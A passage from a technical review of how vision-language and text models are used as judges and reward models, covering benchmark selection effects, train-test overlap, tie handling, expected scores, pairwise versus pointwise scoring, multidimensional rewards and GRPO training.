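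The pairwise critic's category scores come from *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that lists LLaVA-Critic as a baseline. Part of the pointwise row is calculated from reported results. Li and colleagues report that the pointwise critic led by 9.1 points on hallucination and that the pairwise critic was better on reasoning. The pointwise critic must therefore have scored above 41% on the general pairs to reach its macro average of 52.9%.

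Xiong and colleagues released a single 7B critic trained on both pointwise and pairwise samples, so the two critics are probably one model used with two prompts. If so, the 5.5-point difference between them comes entirely from the scoring pattern.

According to a footnote, the results cover only the pairs for which a program could extract the pointwise scores, but the footnote doesn't give the number of pairs. The reported gains imply that the base model scored 38.2% on this subset, against 36.5% on the full benchmark, so the subset seems slightly easier for it. Leaving out unreadable outputs also helps the pointwise critic. If 10% of the pairs, spread evenly over the categories, had no usable score and counted as errors, its result would fall from 52.9% to 47.6%.

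### A baseline below chance

LLaVA-OneVision-7B's baseline macro average of 38.2% is 11.8 points below the 50% expected from random guessing. The pairwise critic also scored below 50%, while the pointwise critic scored 2.9 points above it. Near 50%, the macro average has a standard error of about 1.7 points on the full benchmark and somewhat more on a subset, so even the pointwise critic's result is not clearly above chance. Li and colleagues do not compare the critics with chance; this comparison uses their figures.

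A coin can do so well because the base model is systematically wrong here. The pairs were chosen partly because a sibling model failed on them, and the base model tends to fail on the same pairs because the two share much of their training. Almost any change in the judge's behavior will correct some of those wrong verdicts, whether it comes from training the judge to judge well, a different prompt or random noise.

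InternVL2-8B gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It is about as large as LLaVA-OneVision-7B, does about as well on random pairs, and had no critic training. It averaged 38.3% on the general and hallucination categories. The pairwise critic averaged 41.0%, less than three points higher, so most of its gain in these categories could come from escaping the filter's penalty. The pointwise critic averaged at least 49%, which is harder to explain this way.

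The improvement is also concentrated where the filter had an effect. Compared with the base model's scores on all pairs, the pairwise critic gained 27.6 points on hallucination, 2.1 on general questions and 2.9 on reasoning. The reasoning pairs had not gone through the filter, and the base model already scored above chance on them, at 57.1%. With 318 reasoning pairs, a gain of 2.9 points is about one standard error of a single score. The pointwise critic gained even less.

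Later critics show the same pattern. Dai and colleagues trained CAREVL from LLaVA-OneVision-7B on GPT-4o's judgments. Before training, they gave a group of text-only reward models a caption of each image and separated out the judgments that these models did not confirm. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports results for a critic of the same name and for IXC-2.5-Reward, an earlier reward model that Dai and colleagues also list.

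| Judge | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, pairwise | 47.7 | 60.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, from Dai and colleagues | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| CAREVL, from LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.9 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.0 | 61.0 |

Accuracy on hallucination spans 60 points in this table, while accuracy on reasoning spans less than six. The judges don't all have the same base model, but Dai and colleagues repeated their training with two other base models. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 47.2 points on hallucination and 5.2 on reasoning, and Llama-3.2-11B gained 30.4 and 4.2. Llama had no relative among the filter models and gained less on hallucination than the other two, which fits the filter explanation. Part of the contrast may still be real. Training on preference data could teach a model to look for invented objects without teaching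 it to solve exam questions, in which case reasoning would improve slowly on any benchmark.

### Whether pointwise scoring is better

The pointwise critic's lead of 5.5 points is less likely to be noise than either critic's distance from 50%, because both judged the same pairs. But it doesn't establish that pointwise scoring is the better method. The four filter models compared responses in pairs, with the same prompt that Li and colleagues later used to evaluate judges, so the benchmark collects pairs on which pairwise comparison fails, at least for small models. A judge that sees two restroom descriptions side by side may be drawn to the longer list of details, whereas a judge that scores each description alone can't compare their lengths. Pointwise scoring could therefore beat pairwise comparison on these pairs and still do worse on ordinary ones. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tested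 judges of generated videos, found closer agreement with people when the judges compared videos directly.

The experiment also lacks a control for the scoring pattern. Both gains are measured from the same baseline of 38.2%, which implies that the untrained model was tested in only one way, presumably by pairwise comparison as in the main results. The pointwise critic differs from this baseline in both training and scoring pattern, so its gain of 14.7 points combines the two effects. Having the untrained model score each answer separately would show how much comes from the scoring pattern alone. The pairwise critic differs only in training, so its gain of 9.2 points is the better estimate of how much training helped on this benchmark.

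Ties add another uncertainty, because the description of the experiment gives no rule for answers with equal scores. If Li and colleagues broke ties at random, this would have moved the pointwise critic's accuracy toward 50%, which would count as an improvement over the 38.2% baseline.

### Evidence from pairs without the filter

The simplest check would be to run LLaVA-Critic on the random pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 66.6% on them, low enough for a real improvement to show. But Li and colleagues report no results for any critic on these pairs.

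Other unfiltered tests suggest that the training did help. It raised the 7B model's accuracy on WildVision votes from 64.0% to 72.2% (see the previous section). Some of the pairs in VL-RewardBench's general category also come from WildVision, but the same critic scored 34.3% on that category in pairwise comparison. The gap between the two scores suggests how unrepresentative the filtered pairs are.

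Dai and colleagues also report results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, an earlier test set by Chen and colleagues that did not go through this filter. When judges could declare a tie, LLaVA-OneVision-7B agreed with the human annotators on 42.6% of pairs and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 55.6%. *LLaVA-Critic* reports that critic training raised an older base model, LLaVA-NeXT with 8 billion parameters, from 46.1% to 54.7% on the same test. Some of this improvement may come from learning when to call a tie, because the critic's training data included tied pairs. Even so, gains of 8 to 13 points on tests that weren't selected against the base model are better evidence for critic training than the 14.7 points on VL-RewardBench.

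Results on the same test also cast doubt on how well VL-RewardBench ranks critics. CAREVL and the pairwise LLaVA-Critic have the same base model, but CAREVL's macro average on VL-RewardBench is 67.4%, 20 points higher than LLaVA-Critic's. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, CAREVL reaches 54.9%, slightly below LLaVA-Critic's 55.6%, so its advantage on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs did not carry over.

### Overlap between training and test data

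LLaVA-Critic's training data and VL-RewardBench also share two sources, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. Li and colleagues used a human-checked subset of VLFeedback for the general category and put every RLHF-V sample into the candidate pool for the hallucination category. The critic may therefore have seen some of the test pairs, with their correct labels, during training. There is no mention of removing these pairs in the description of the experiment.

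Training on data from one of the benchmark's own sources does not guarantee a higher score. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one scoring layer on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which is also a source of the benchmark's hallucination pairs, and another on 15,000 pairs made from altered captions. The layer trained on RLAIF-V scored 2 to 5 points lower than the other on VL-RewardBench, and it also scored lower on the hallucination pairs.

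However, these layers have only a few thousand parameters, so they have little room to memorise individual pairs. A critic with 7 billion parameters could behave differently.

LLaVA-Critic's scores suggest that memorisation was not the main reason for its gain. VLFeedback supplied by far the most training pairs, yet the pairwise critic improved by only 2.1 points on the general category. The RLHF-V pairs entered the training data as pairwise comparisons, so memorised labels should have helped the pairwise critic most, but the pointwise critic did better on hallucination. Overlap with RLHF-V could still account for some of the improvement on hallucination, though no published figure measures how much.

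Dai and colleagues also drew on VLFeedback and RLHF-V. They write that they checked for overlap with their test sets and found none, but they do not describe the check. They had five models write new answers to the questions, so their critic should not have seen the benchmark's exact answer pairs, even where it had seen the same image and question. *Rationale Matters* reports that a later critic scored 93.08% on hallucination and 75.22% overall. It is hard to tell how much of such a score reflects better judging without a count of the items the training and test sets share.

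Removing training items shared with a benchmark does not always lower a model's score. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 training prompts for its text-only reward models possibly overlapped with RewardBench. When the researchers removed the affected data and retrained the models with the same settings, the scores went up.

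## GenArena and the judgment distribution: changing how verdicts become scores

A developer can sometimes get better results from a judge without training it. On VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-Critic scored 52.9% in pointwise scoring and 47.4% in pairwise comparison, probably with the same weights. The developer can also change the prompt, read more of the judge's output, or ask the same question twice with the answers swapped. These changes take little compute, but much of the evidence for them comes from judges that read only text.

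### How ties change the reported accuracy

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied VLMs as judges of generated images, edited images and generated videos, where the judge decides which of two outputs better follows an instruction. In one test, Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model without critic training, rated edited images one at a time from 0 to 10. The images came in pairs from EditScore-Bench, which records which image in each pair people preferred. The judge scored the preferred image higher in 58.3% of pairs, equal in 23.5%, and lower in 18.2%.

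With pairwise comparison, the same model reached 83.7% on this benchmark. The size of the improvement depends on how the evaluator counts the pointwise ties.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Pointwise accuracy | Lead of pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 58.3 | 58.3% | 25.4 points |
| Count as half | 58.3 + 23.5 / 2 | 70.1% | 13.6 points |
| Leave out | 58.3 / (58.3 + 18.2) | 76.2% | 7.5 points |

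Li, Qu and colleagues use the first rule, which gives the largest gain. The second rule, which gives a tie half a point, is fairer if someone has to pick an image anyway, because a random choice between tied images is right half the time. The third leaves out the pairs that the pointwise judge could not separate, which are probably harder than average, so this rule overstates the pointwise judge's accuracy. Pairwise comparison scores higher under all three rules, but almost half of the reported gain disappears under the second rule.

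### GenArena's pairwise comparisons

In GenArena's procedure, the judge sees the instruction and both outputs and must name a winner. It then judges the same pair with the positions swapped. If it picks the same output both times, that output wins. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie. If the 83.7% comes from both orders, it may also depend on a rule for ties.

The table gives pointwise accuracy followed by pairwise accuracy, in percent. GenAI-Bench is another set of human preferences, and UnifiedReward is a critic trained from Qwen3-VL 8B.

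| Judge | Generated images, GenAI-Bench | Edited images, EditScore-Bench | Generated videos, GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1 → 60.5 | 58.3 → 83.7 | 62.0 → 73.3 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2 → 54.7 | 68.3 → 87.2 | 63.0 → 76.6 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7 → 61.9 | 53.4 → 75.0 | Not reported |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2 → 67.0 | 75.0 → 73.3 | 69.1 → 78.6 |

All three untrained models improve on every test. The trained critic gains less on generated images and loses 1.7 points on edited ones. On edited images, the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B with pairwise comparison beats the critic under either scoring pattern. Changing the prompt doesn't make critic training unnecessary, because UnifiedReward still leads its base model by more than five points in pairwise comparison on the other two tests.

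Li, Qu and colleagues also conclude that open models can outperform leading commercial ones. GLM reached 87.2%, well above the 75.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5, but GPT-5 was scoring pointwise. The comparison shows that a small model with a good procedure can beat a stronger model with a worse one, but leaves open which would win if both compared images in pairs.

The researchers tested the ban on ties separately, on GenAI-Bench pairs where people could also declare a tie. When the judge was allowed to call ties, it did so in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference, and it picked the wrong winner in fewer than 7%. Its accuracy on these pairs was 54.9%, against 83.9% when it had to choose. Counting each tie as half correct would raise the lower figure to about 74%, which leaves a gain of about ten points from banning ties. If the judge's other verdicts stayed the same, it chose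 correctly in about three-quarters of the pairs it had previously called ties, so in most of these cases it had enough information to choose but called a tie when it could.

A judge that must pick a winner in a single comparison can't identify pairs that are equally good. The judge with a tie option recognised 65.4% of the pairs that people had called ties. Having the judge compare each pair in both orders recovers some ties, but it also produces a tie when one output is better and position bias overrides the difference.

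### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

GenArena turns the verdicts into a ranking of image models with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400)).

The program chooses the ratings that make all the observed results most probable, and counts a tie as half a win for each model. On basic image editing, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 has a rating of 1162 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 has 1065, so the formula gives GPT Image 1.5 a 64% chance of winning a comparison. On tasks that combine several reference images, their ratings are 1259 and 793, and its chance is 94%.

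Contradictory verdicts narrow the gaps between ratings. Suppose one model wins 80% of its comparisons with another, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. If position bias turns 30% of the comparisons into ties and the first model still wins 80% of the rest, its score falls to 71%, counting each tie as half a win, and the gap shrinks to 156 points. The two models stay in the same order.

The benchmark has 6,086 instructions. Its judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, agreed with people on only 68.0% of pairs in a validation test. A ranking can still be much more accurate than the individual verdicts because random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, though a consistent bias, such as a preference for brighter colours, would not.

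Li, Qu and colleagues compared their rankings with that of LMArena, a website where people vote on the outputs of anonymous models. For seven image-editing models, the Elo ranking from pairwise comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, against 0.36 for a ranking by pointwise scores. They attribute the improvement to the switch from scoring to comparing, but the judge also changed. Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons, while the pointwise scores came from GPT-4.1 and were mostly taken from other papers. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only seven models, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.29 to 0.98 for the Elo ranking and −0.54 to 0.87 for the pointwise ranking. The accuracy results are better evidence for pairwise comparison because they hold the judge fixed.

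Another controlled test measured consistency by having Qwen3-VL 8B judge each pair five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and about 0 for chance agreement. Pairwise comparison raised alpha from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench and from 0.73 to 0.86 on GenAI-Bench. Ties probably explain part of this increase too. If a judge scores two images 7 and 7 in one run and 7 and 8 in the next, the pointwise verdict changes from a tie to a win, although only one score changed, and by a single point.

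### The expected score

A judge that prints "4" has usually given some probability to 3 and 5 as well. The printed rating keeps only the most probable token and throws the rest away. A developer with access to the token probabilities can calculate an expected score instead. If p(k) is the probability of rating k on a scale from 1 to K, and the probabilities add up to 1, then

expected score = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to K.

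In this invented example, two answers tie at 4 by their most probable rating.

| Rating | Probability for answer 1 | Probability for answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Expected score | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The expected score of answer 1 is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3. The judge's probability was split mainly between "good" and "very good" for this answer, and between "good" and "average" for the other. The expected score keeps that difference and takes no extra calls to the judge.

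Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this idea with four text-only judges (GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two sets of text preference pairs. The expected score was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for pointwise scoring from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, without written reasoning and with half a point for each tie.

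| Judge | Most probable rating | Expected score | Share of pairs tied by the most probable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. On the pairs where Llama's most probable ratings tied, the expected score was right 69% of the time, 19 points better than a random choice. These pairs are 35% of the set, so breaking the ties should add about 6.7 points to overall accuracy, close to the measured gain of 7.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, and the measured gain is 4.0.

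Asking for ratings on a finer scale doesn't eliminate ties. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and Llama's ties fell only to 24%. The judges may have kept using a few familiar numbers. Ties almost disappeared when the researchers calculated the expected score on the 99-point scale and rounded it to a whole number, so the probabilities contained the finer information.

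Lowering an answer's score when the judge assigned some probability to much worse ratings also raised accuracy, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. The penalty is reasonable, since a small probability of a very low rating may mean that the judge partly detected a serious error. But most of the benefit comes from using the expected score.

### Reasoning before the verdict

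Developers often tell a judge to explain its reasoning before rating. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this tended to make scores less accurate. The expected score was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used ratings. Llama's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without.

The researchers attribute this to the judge committing to a rating as it writes its reasoning. Before writing anything, it may split its probability between a 3 and a 5. Once it has written that an answer is incomplete, a low rating is almost certain, and the probability concentrates on one number. The measured distributions fit this explanation. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the rating, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

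Reasoning still helped the smaller judges when they had to name the better of two answers. Prometheus-2-7B, a text critic, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it. A small model may be unable to compare two long answers in a single step, in which case reasoning is worth using even though it loses fine-grained probabilities.

The tests also used only one short reasoning prompt for each setting and one piece of reasoning per verdict. Averaging the scores from several pieces of reasoning might restore some of the lost uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The result is a good reason to check whether reasoning helps a particular judge, but it does not show that judges should never reason.

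It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to VLMs. Ties affect accuracy in the same way, and Qwen3-VL 8B ties on 23.5% of pairs, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If an expected score broke those ties correctly 70% of the time, roughly the rate for the text judges, pointwise accuracy on EditScore-Bench would rise from 58.3% to about 75%. Pairwise comparison would still be about nine points ahead. But if a VLM fails to detect a detail in a picture, it may give both images the same probabilities, and the expected score can't break the tie.

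### Averaging preferences over both orders

The same approach works for pairwise comparison. A judge that answers "A" gives some probability to "B" as well, and Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, calculate a preference probability from the two. If z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the tokens A and B, the probability of A is

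P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

To reduce position bias, the developer has the judge compare the answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities for the same answer. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The judge picks whichever answer comes first, so GenArena's rule would record a tie. The average is 0.65, which favours answer 1, because answer 1 got a higher probability when it came first (0.90) than answer 2 did when it came first (0.60).

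Like LLaVA-Critic's relative scores, the average cancels a constant position bonus but not one that depends on the answers.

For a judge with severe position bias, accuracy depends heavily on whether the results from the two answer orders are combined before or after taking a verdict. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare text answers in both orders, with ties allowed. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking one verdict gave 73.1%, with the same two comparisons per pair. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, the first method discarded information about which preference was stronger.

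Cheng and colleagues tested how much judging each pair in both orders adds to judging it in only one. They used text-only judges on three sets of conversations and excluded pairs that people had called ties.

| Conversations | One order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| Social chat | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Dialogue comprehension | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Accuracy fell on one set and rose slightly on the other two. Each set has at most 600 pairs, so differences of this size are weak evidence. These judges seem to have had little position bias, and in that case doubling the number of calls improves accuracy very little. A developer can check a judge for position bias by running a sample of pairs in both orders and counting the contradictions.

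Preference probabilities also let ties be handled more flexibly. Cheng and colleagues accept a verdict only if the probability is far enough from 0.5, and send the remaining pairs to people. They choose the cut-off on pairs with human labels, so that accepted but wrong verdicts make up at most about 10% of all pairs. With probabilities from one order, the judge settled 81.5% of the emotional-support pairs but only 34.6% of the social-chat pairs. A fixed rule like GenArena's can't adjust like this, because it records a tie only when the verdict flips. However, the cut-off has to be set for each judge, since one model needed about 0.05 and another about 0.20 for a similar level of risk.

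### High correlation and poor Best-of-N choices

A judge's scores can agree well with a reference overall and still be nearly useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026) showed this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using text-only judges on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the text counterpart of the image votes above. Each prompt had four answers, each with a reference quality score. GPT-5 rated the answers one at a time from 0 to 100.

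Over all answers, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference was 0.47, which many developers would accept. The measure that matters for Best-of-N is how much of the possible improvement the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices).

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

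This happens because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose an easy question has two answers with qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard question has two with 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that gives both easy answers 80 and both hard answers 30 has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. Its scores separate the easy question from the hard one, but they tie the two answers to each question, so its recovery is zero. In the real data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

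LLaVA-Critic's correlation of 0.732 with GPT-4o is also computed across answers to different questions, so it may reflect the critic's ability to recognise questions that models answer badly more than its ability to choose between answers. Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't have this weakness, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

Ties made GPT-5's choices worse. It used only about 20 different ratings on the 101-point scale and gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 matched pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in the choice between two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the reference preferred one answer but pointwise scoring had produced a tie, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. As with Qwen3-VL 8B, the judge could often distinguish between answers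 it had rated equally.

A simple rescaling of the ratings couldn't fix this. It raised the overall correlation by an average of about 23% across five judges, but left recovery almost unchanged. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer scores highest.

The problem also varies in severity between judges. On a sample of 500 prompts, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.47, 0.27 and 23.8%. Anyone using a VLM judge for Best-of-N should measure recovery on answers to the same image and question, because a pooled correlation can hide a difference this large.

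The choice of answers also affects a judge's measured performance. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. These gains came from an easier test, since the judge was no better at separating good answers from slightly worse ones.

### VL-MDR: separate scores for separate qualities

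An expected score still reduces an answer to one number on one scale. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VL-MDR, a reward model that scores several qualities and then combines the scores. Unlike the methods above, it requires training, so a developer can't apply it to an existing judge by changing the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added three small output layers.

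VL-MDR has 21 quality dimensions, including object counting, object location, geometry and harmful content. Its first output layer reads the image and question and selects the three most relevant dimensions. The second gives the answer a score on each dimension. The third also reads only the image and question, and assigns the selected dimensions weights that add up to 1. The reward is

R = Σ α_k · σ(s_k),

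where the sum runs over the selected dimensions, s_k is the answer's raw score on dimension k, α_k is the weight, and σ converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how many cups are on a table, and the model selects counting, location and common-sense reasoning with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on these dimensions gets a weighted total of 0.81. A well-argued answer with the wrong count might score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 0.57. The weights don't depend on the answer, so both answers to a question are judged by the same standard. However, an error on an unselected dimension has no direct effect on the reward. Harmful advice in the answer about cups, for example, would reduce the reward only if it also lowered one of the three selected scores.

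Chen, Huang and colleagues built their training data from about 414,000 preference pairs in seven datasets. Three large VLMs identified the relevant dimensions and compared the answers on them. The researchers kept a pair only if the models agreed with each other and with the original label, which left about 321,000 pairs. This filter removes many labelling errors, but it also removes pairs that the models misjudge, which may be the pairs a new judge could learn most from.

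Training teaches VL-MDR to choose the labelled dimensions and to rank the answers on each dimension and overall. If one answer is better, training penalizes the model unless that answer's score leads by at least 0.3. If the answers are tied, the penalty is the square of the difference between their scores, so equal scores are the correct output.

For the ablations, the researchers trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

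| Version | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no dimensions | 64.55% | 60.87% |
| 21 dimensions with selection, but no labels for the separate scores | 68.72% | 65.94% |
| 7 broad dimensions, labelled | 67.12% | 64.20% |
| 21 dimensions, labelled, without selection | 69.77% | 68.51% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.81% | 69.96% |

The full model's macro average is 9.1 points higher than the single score's. More than half of this gain remains when the separate scores have no labels of their own, so part of it comes from the structure of the output. Labels for each dimension add another 4.0 points. Selecting dimensions adds only 1.5 points to the macro average and 1.0 to overall accuracy, which is within the sampling error of a benchmark with about 1,250 pairs. The evidence is therefore stronger for scoring many dimensions than for selecting a few of them.

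Accuracy was highest with three active dimensions, but each training example also had three labelled dimensions, so this may reflect the labels more than the number of qualities that matter. The researchers also compared the different numbers of dimensions on the benchmark they used for the final result, which slightly favours the setting they chose.

Trained on all the data, VL-MDR reached a macro average of 71.84%. UnifiedReward-Think, a critic that writes out its reasoning, reached 71.82% but took 0.518 GPU-hours for the benchmark, against 0.218 for VL-MDR. VL-MDR is faster because it produces its scores without generating text. Its accuracy figure calls for more caution, since four of its seven training sources also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench. Although its list of dimensions includes harmful content, VL-MDR scored only 51.2% on the safety questions of Multimodal RewardBench, while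 an earlier reward model of the same size scored 92.9%.

### Why pointwise and pairwise results conflict

The studies disagree about which scoring pattern is better, and results sometimes conflict within a single study. For Wang and colleagues, the table compares each pattern's best result when scoring uses the judge's whole distribution.

| Test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, by Li, Wei and colleagues | LLaVA-Critic, 7B | Pointwise ahead by 5.5 points |
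| EditScore-Bench, by Li, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B | Pairwise ahead by 25.4 points |
| EditScore-Bench, by Li, Qu and colleagues | UnifiedReward, 8B | Pointwise ahead by 1.7 points |
| RewardBench, by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, text only | Pairwise ahead by 2.5 points |
| RewardBench, by Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, text only | Pointwise ahead by 2.5 points |

Changing only how scores are extracted can reverse whether pointwise or pairwise scoring is more accurate. When the most probable rating is used as the score, Llama's best pointwise accuracy on RewardBench is 72.2%, compared with 75.2% when it rates both answers in one prompt. With expected scores, pointwise accuracy rises to 79.3% and pairwise accuracy to 76.8% for the same model and answer pairs. Pointwise scoring gains more because it had more ties for the expected scores to break. GenArena reports large gains for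 pairwise comparison, but almost a quarter of the pointwise scores in its test tied. Testing expected scores on the same images would show how much of the gain comes from pairwise comparison itself.

Some of the advantage of pairwise judging probably comes from seeing both answers together. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested text-only judges on answers in 47 language varieties. The judges always rated answers from 1 to 5, and the only difference was whether they saw one answer or both. Seeing both raised agreement with human preferences by 10 to 18 points for all eight models. The ratings also came closer to the human ones, which breaking ties can't explain. The second answer seems to give the judge a standard of comparison. A detailed rubric partly served the same purpose, as it helped much more when the judge saw one answer than when it saw two.

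Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better with pairs and the small models did not because a judge has to be capable enough to use the second answer. The number of parameters is a poor guide to which judges are capable enough, since Qwen3-VL 8B is as small as Llama-3.1-8B and gained a great deal from comparing images.

Critic training can remove the advantage of pairwise comparison over pointwise scoring. On edited images, UnifiedReward's base model gained 25.4 points from pairwise comparison, while UnifiedReward lost 1.7. After training, UnifiedReward was much better than its base model at pointwise scoring but worse at pairwise comparison. LLaVA-Critic's training data contained more pointwise than pairwise samples, which may have contributed to its better pointwise result. VL-RewardBench's filter also favoured pointwise scoring.

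Even for a single judge, the gain from pairwise comparison depends on the task. It helped Qwen3-VL 8B by 25.4 points on edited images but by only 4.5 on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of generated videos. Two edits of one photograph are often identical except for the part the instruction mentions, so the difference is easy to find side by side, whereas two generated videos can differ in every frame.

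The number of answers also matters. Landesberg found that pairwise comparison was much better for choosing between two answers, but in a stricter test with four answers that also accounted for the tokens used, full pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. A developer with a fixed budget could generate more answers instead of making the extra calls that pairwise comparison needs.

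## LLaVA-Critic-R1 and R1-Reward: reinforcement learning on preference labels

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written evaluation for every training example, and the critic also learns any mistakes in those evaluations. Reinforcement learning can use the preference label alone, because the model writes its own reasons and verdict and a program compares the verdict with the label. Training then makes outputs with correct verdicts more probable.

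### From preference label to reward

Developers often use this method on mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final result with an answer key. A preference pair allows the same check. If the label marks answer 2 as better, an output that ends in "2" gets a reward of 1 and an output that ends in "1" gets 0. The program doesn't need to process the image or the reasons given in the output.

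Reinforcement learning can also use pointwise scores as labels. *RoboJudge* (2026) describes a judge of generated videos that receives a reward of 1 if its score exactly matches the reference score and 0 otherwise, so a score that is one point off gets the same reward as one that is far off.

Lucky guesses matter more here than in mathematics, because a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, while a model guessing a numerical result is almost never right. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. This should average out over many pairs, since poor reasoning also leads to wrong verdicts, but the signal from a single pair is noisy.

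### GRPO step by step

LLaVA-Critic-R1 was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text models. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward instead.

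If a group contains G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model judges one pair eight times and six verdicts match the label. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433.

| Step | Each of the six correct outputs | Each of the two wrong outputs |
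|---|---|---|
| Score the verdict | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract the mean, 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct outputs and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. Each wrong output counts three times as much as each correct one because there are fewer wrong outputs. All tokens in an output share one advantage, so an accurate description of the picture becomes less probable if the verdict after it is wrong. GRPO also limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the model.

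If all eight verdicts are correct, the mean is 1 and every output's reward equals it. Every advantage is zero, so the verdicts on this pair don't change the model at all. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact relationship for rewards of 0 and 1. When k of G outputs are correct, the update has a direction, which leads from the wrong outputs toward the correct ones, and a multiplier of

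√( k (G − k) ) / G.

For eight outputs, the multiplier is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.43 when six are, 0.33 when seven are and 0 when all eight are, so the model learns most from pairs on which its verdicts split evenly.

Unanimous groups become common as a critic improves. If each verdict is correct with probability p, a group of G verdicts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 10% at p = 0.75 and 66% at p = 0.95. Bay and Yearick estimate 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports 15.75% from training a model to rate image quality.

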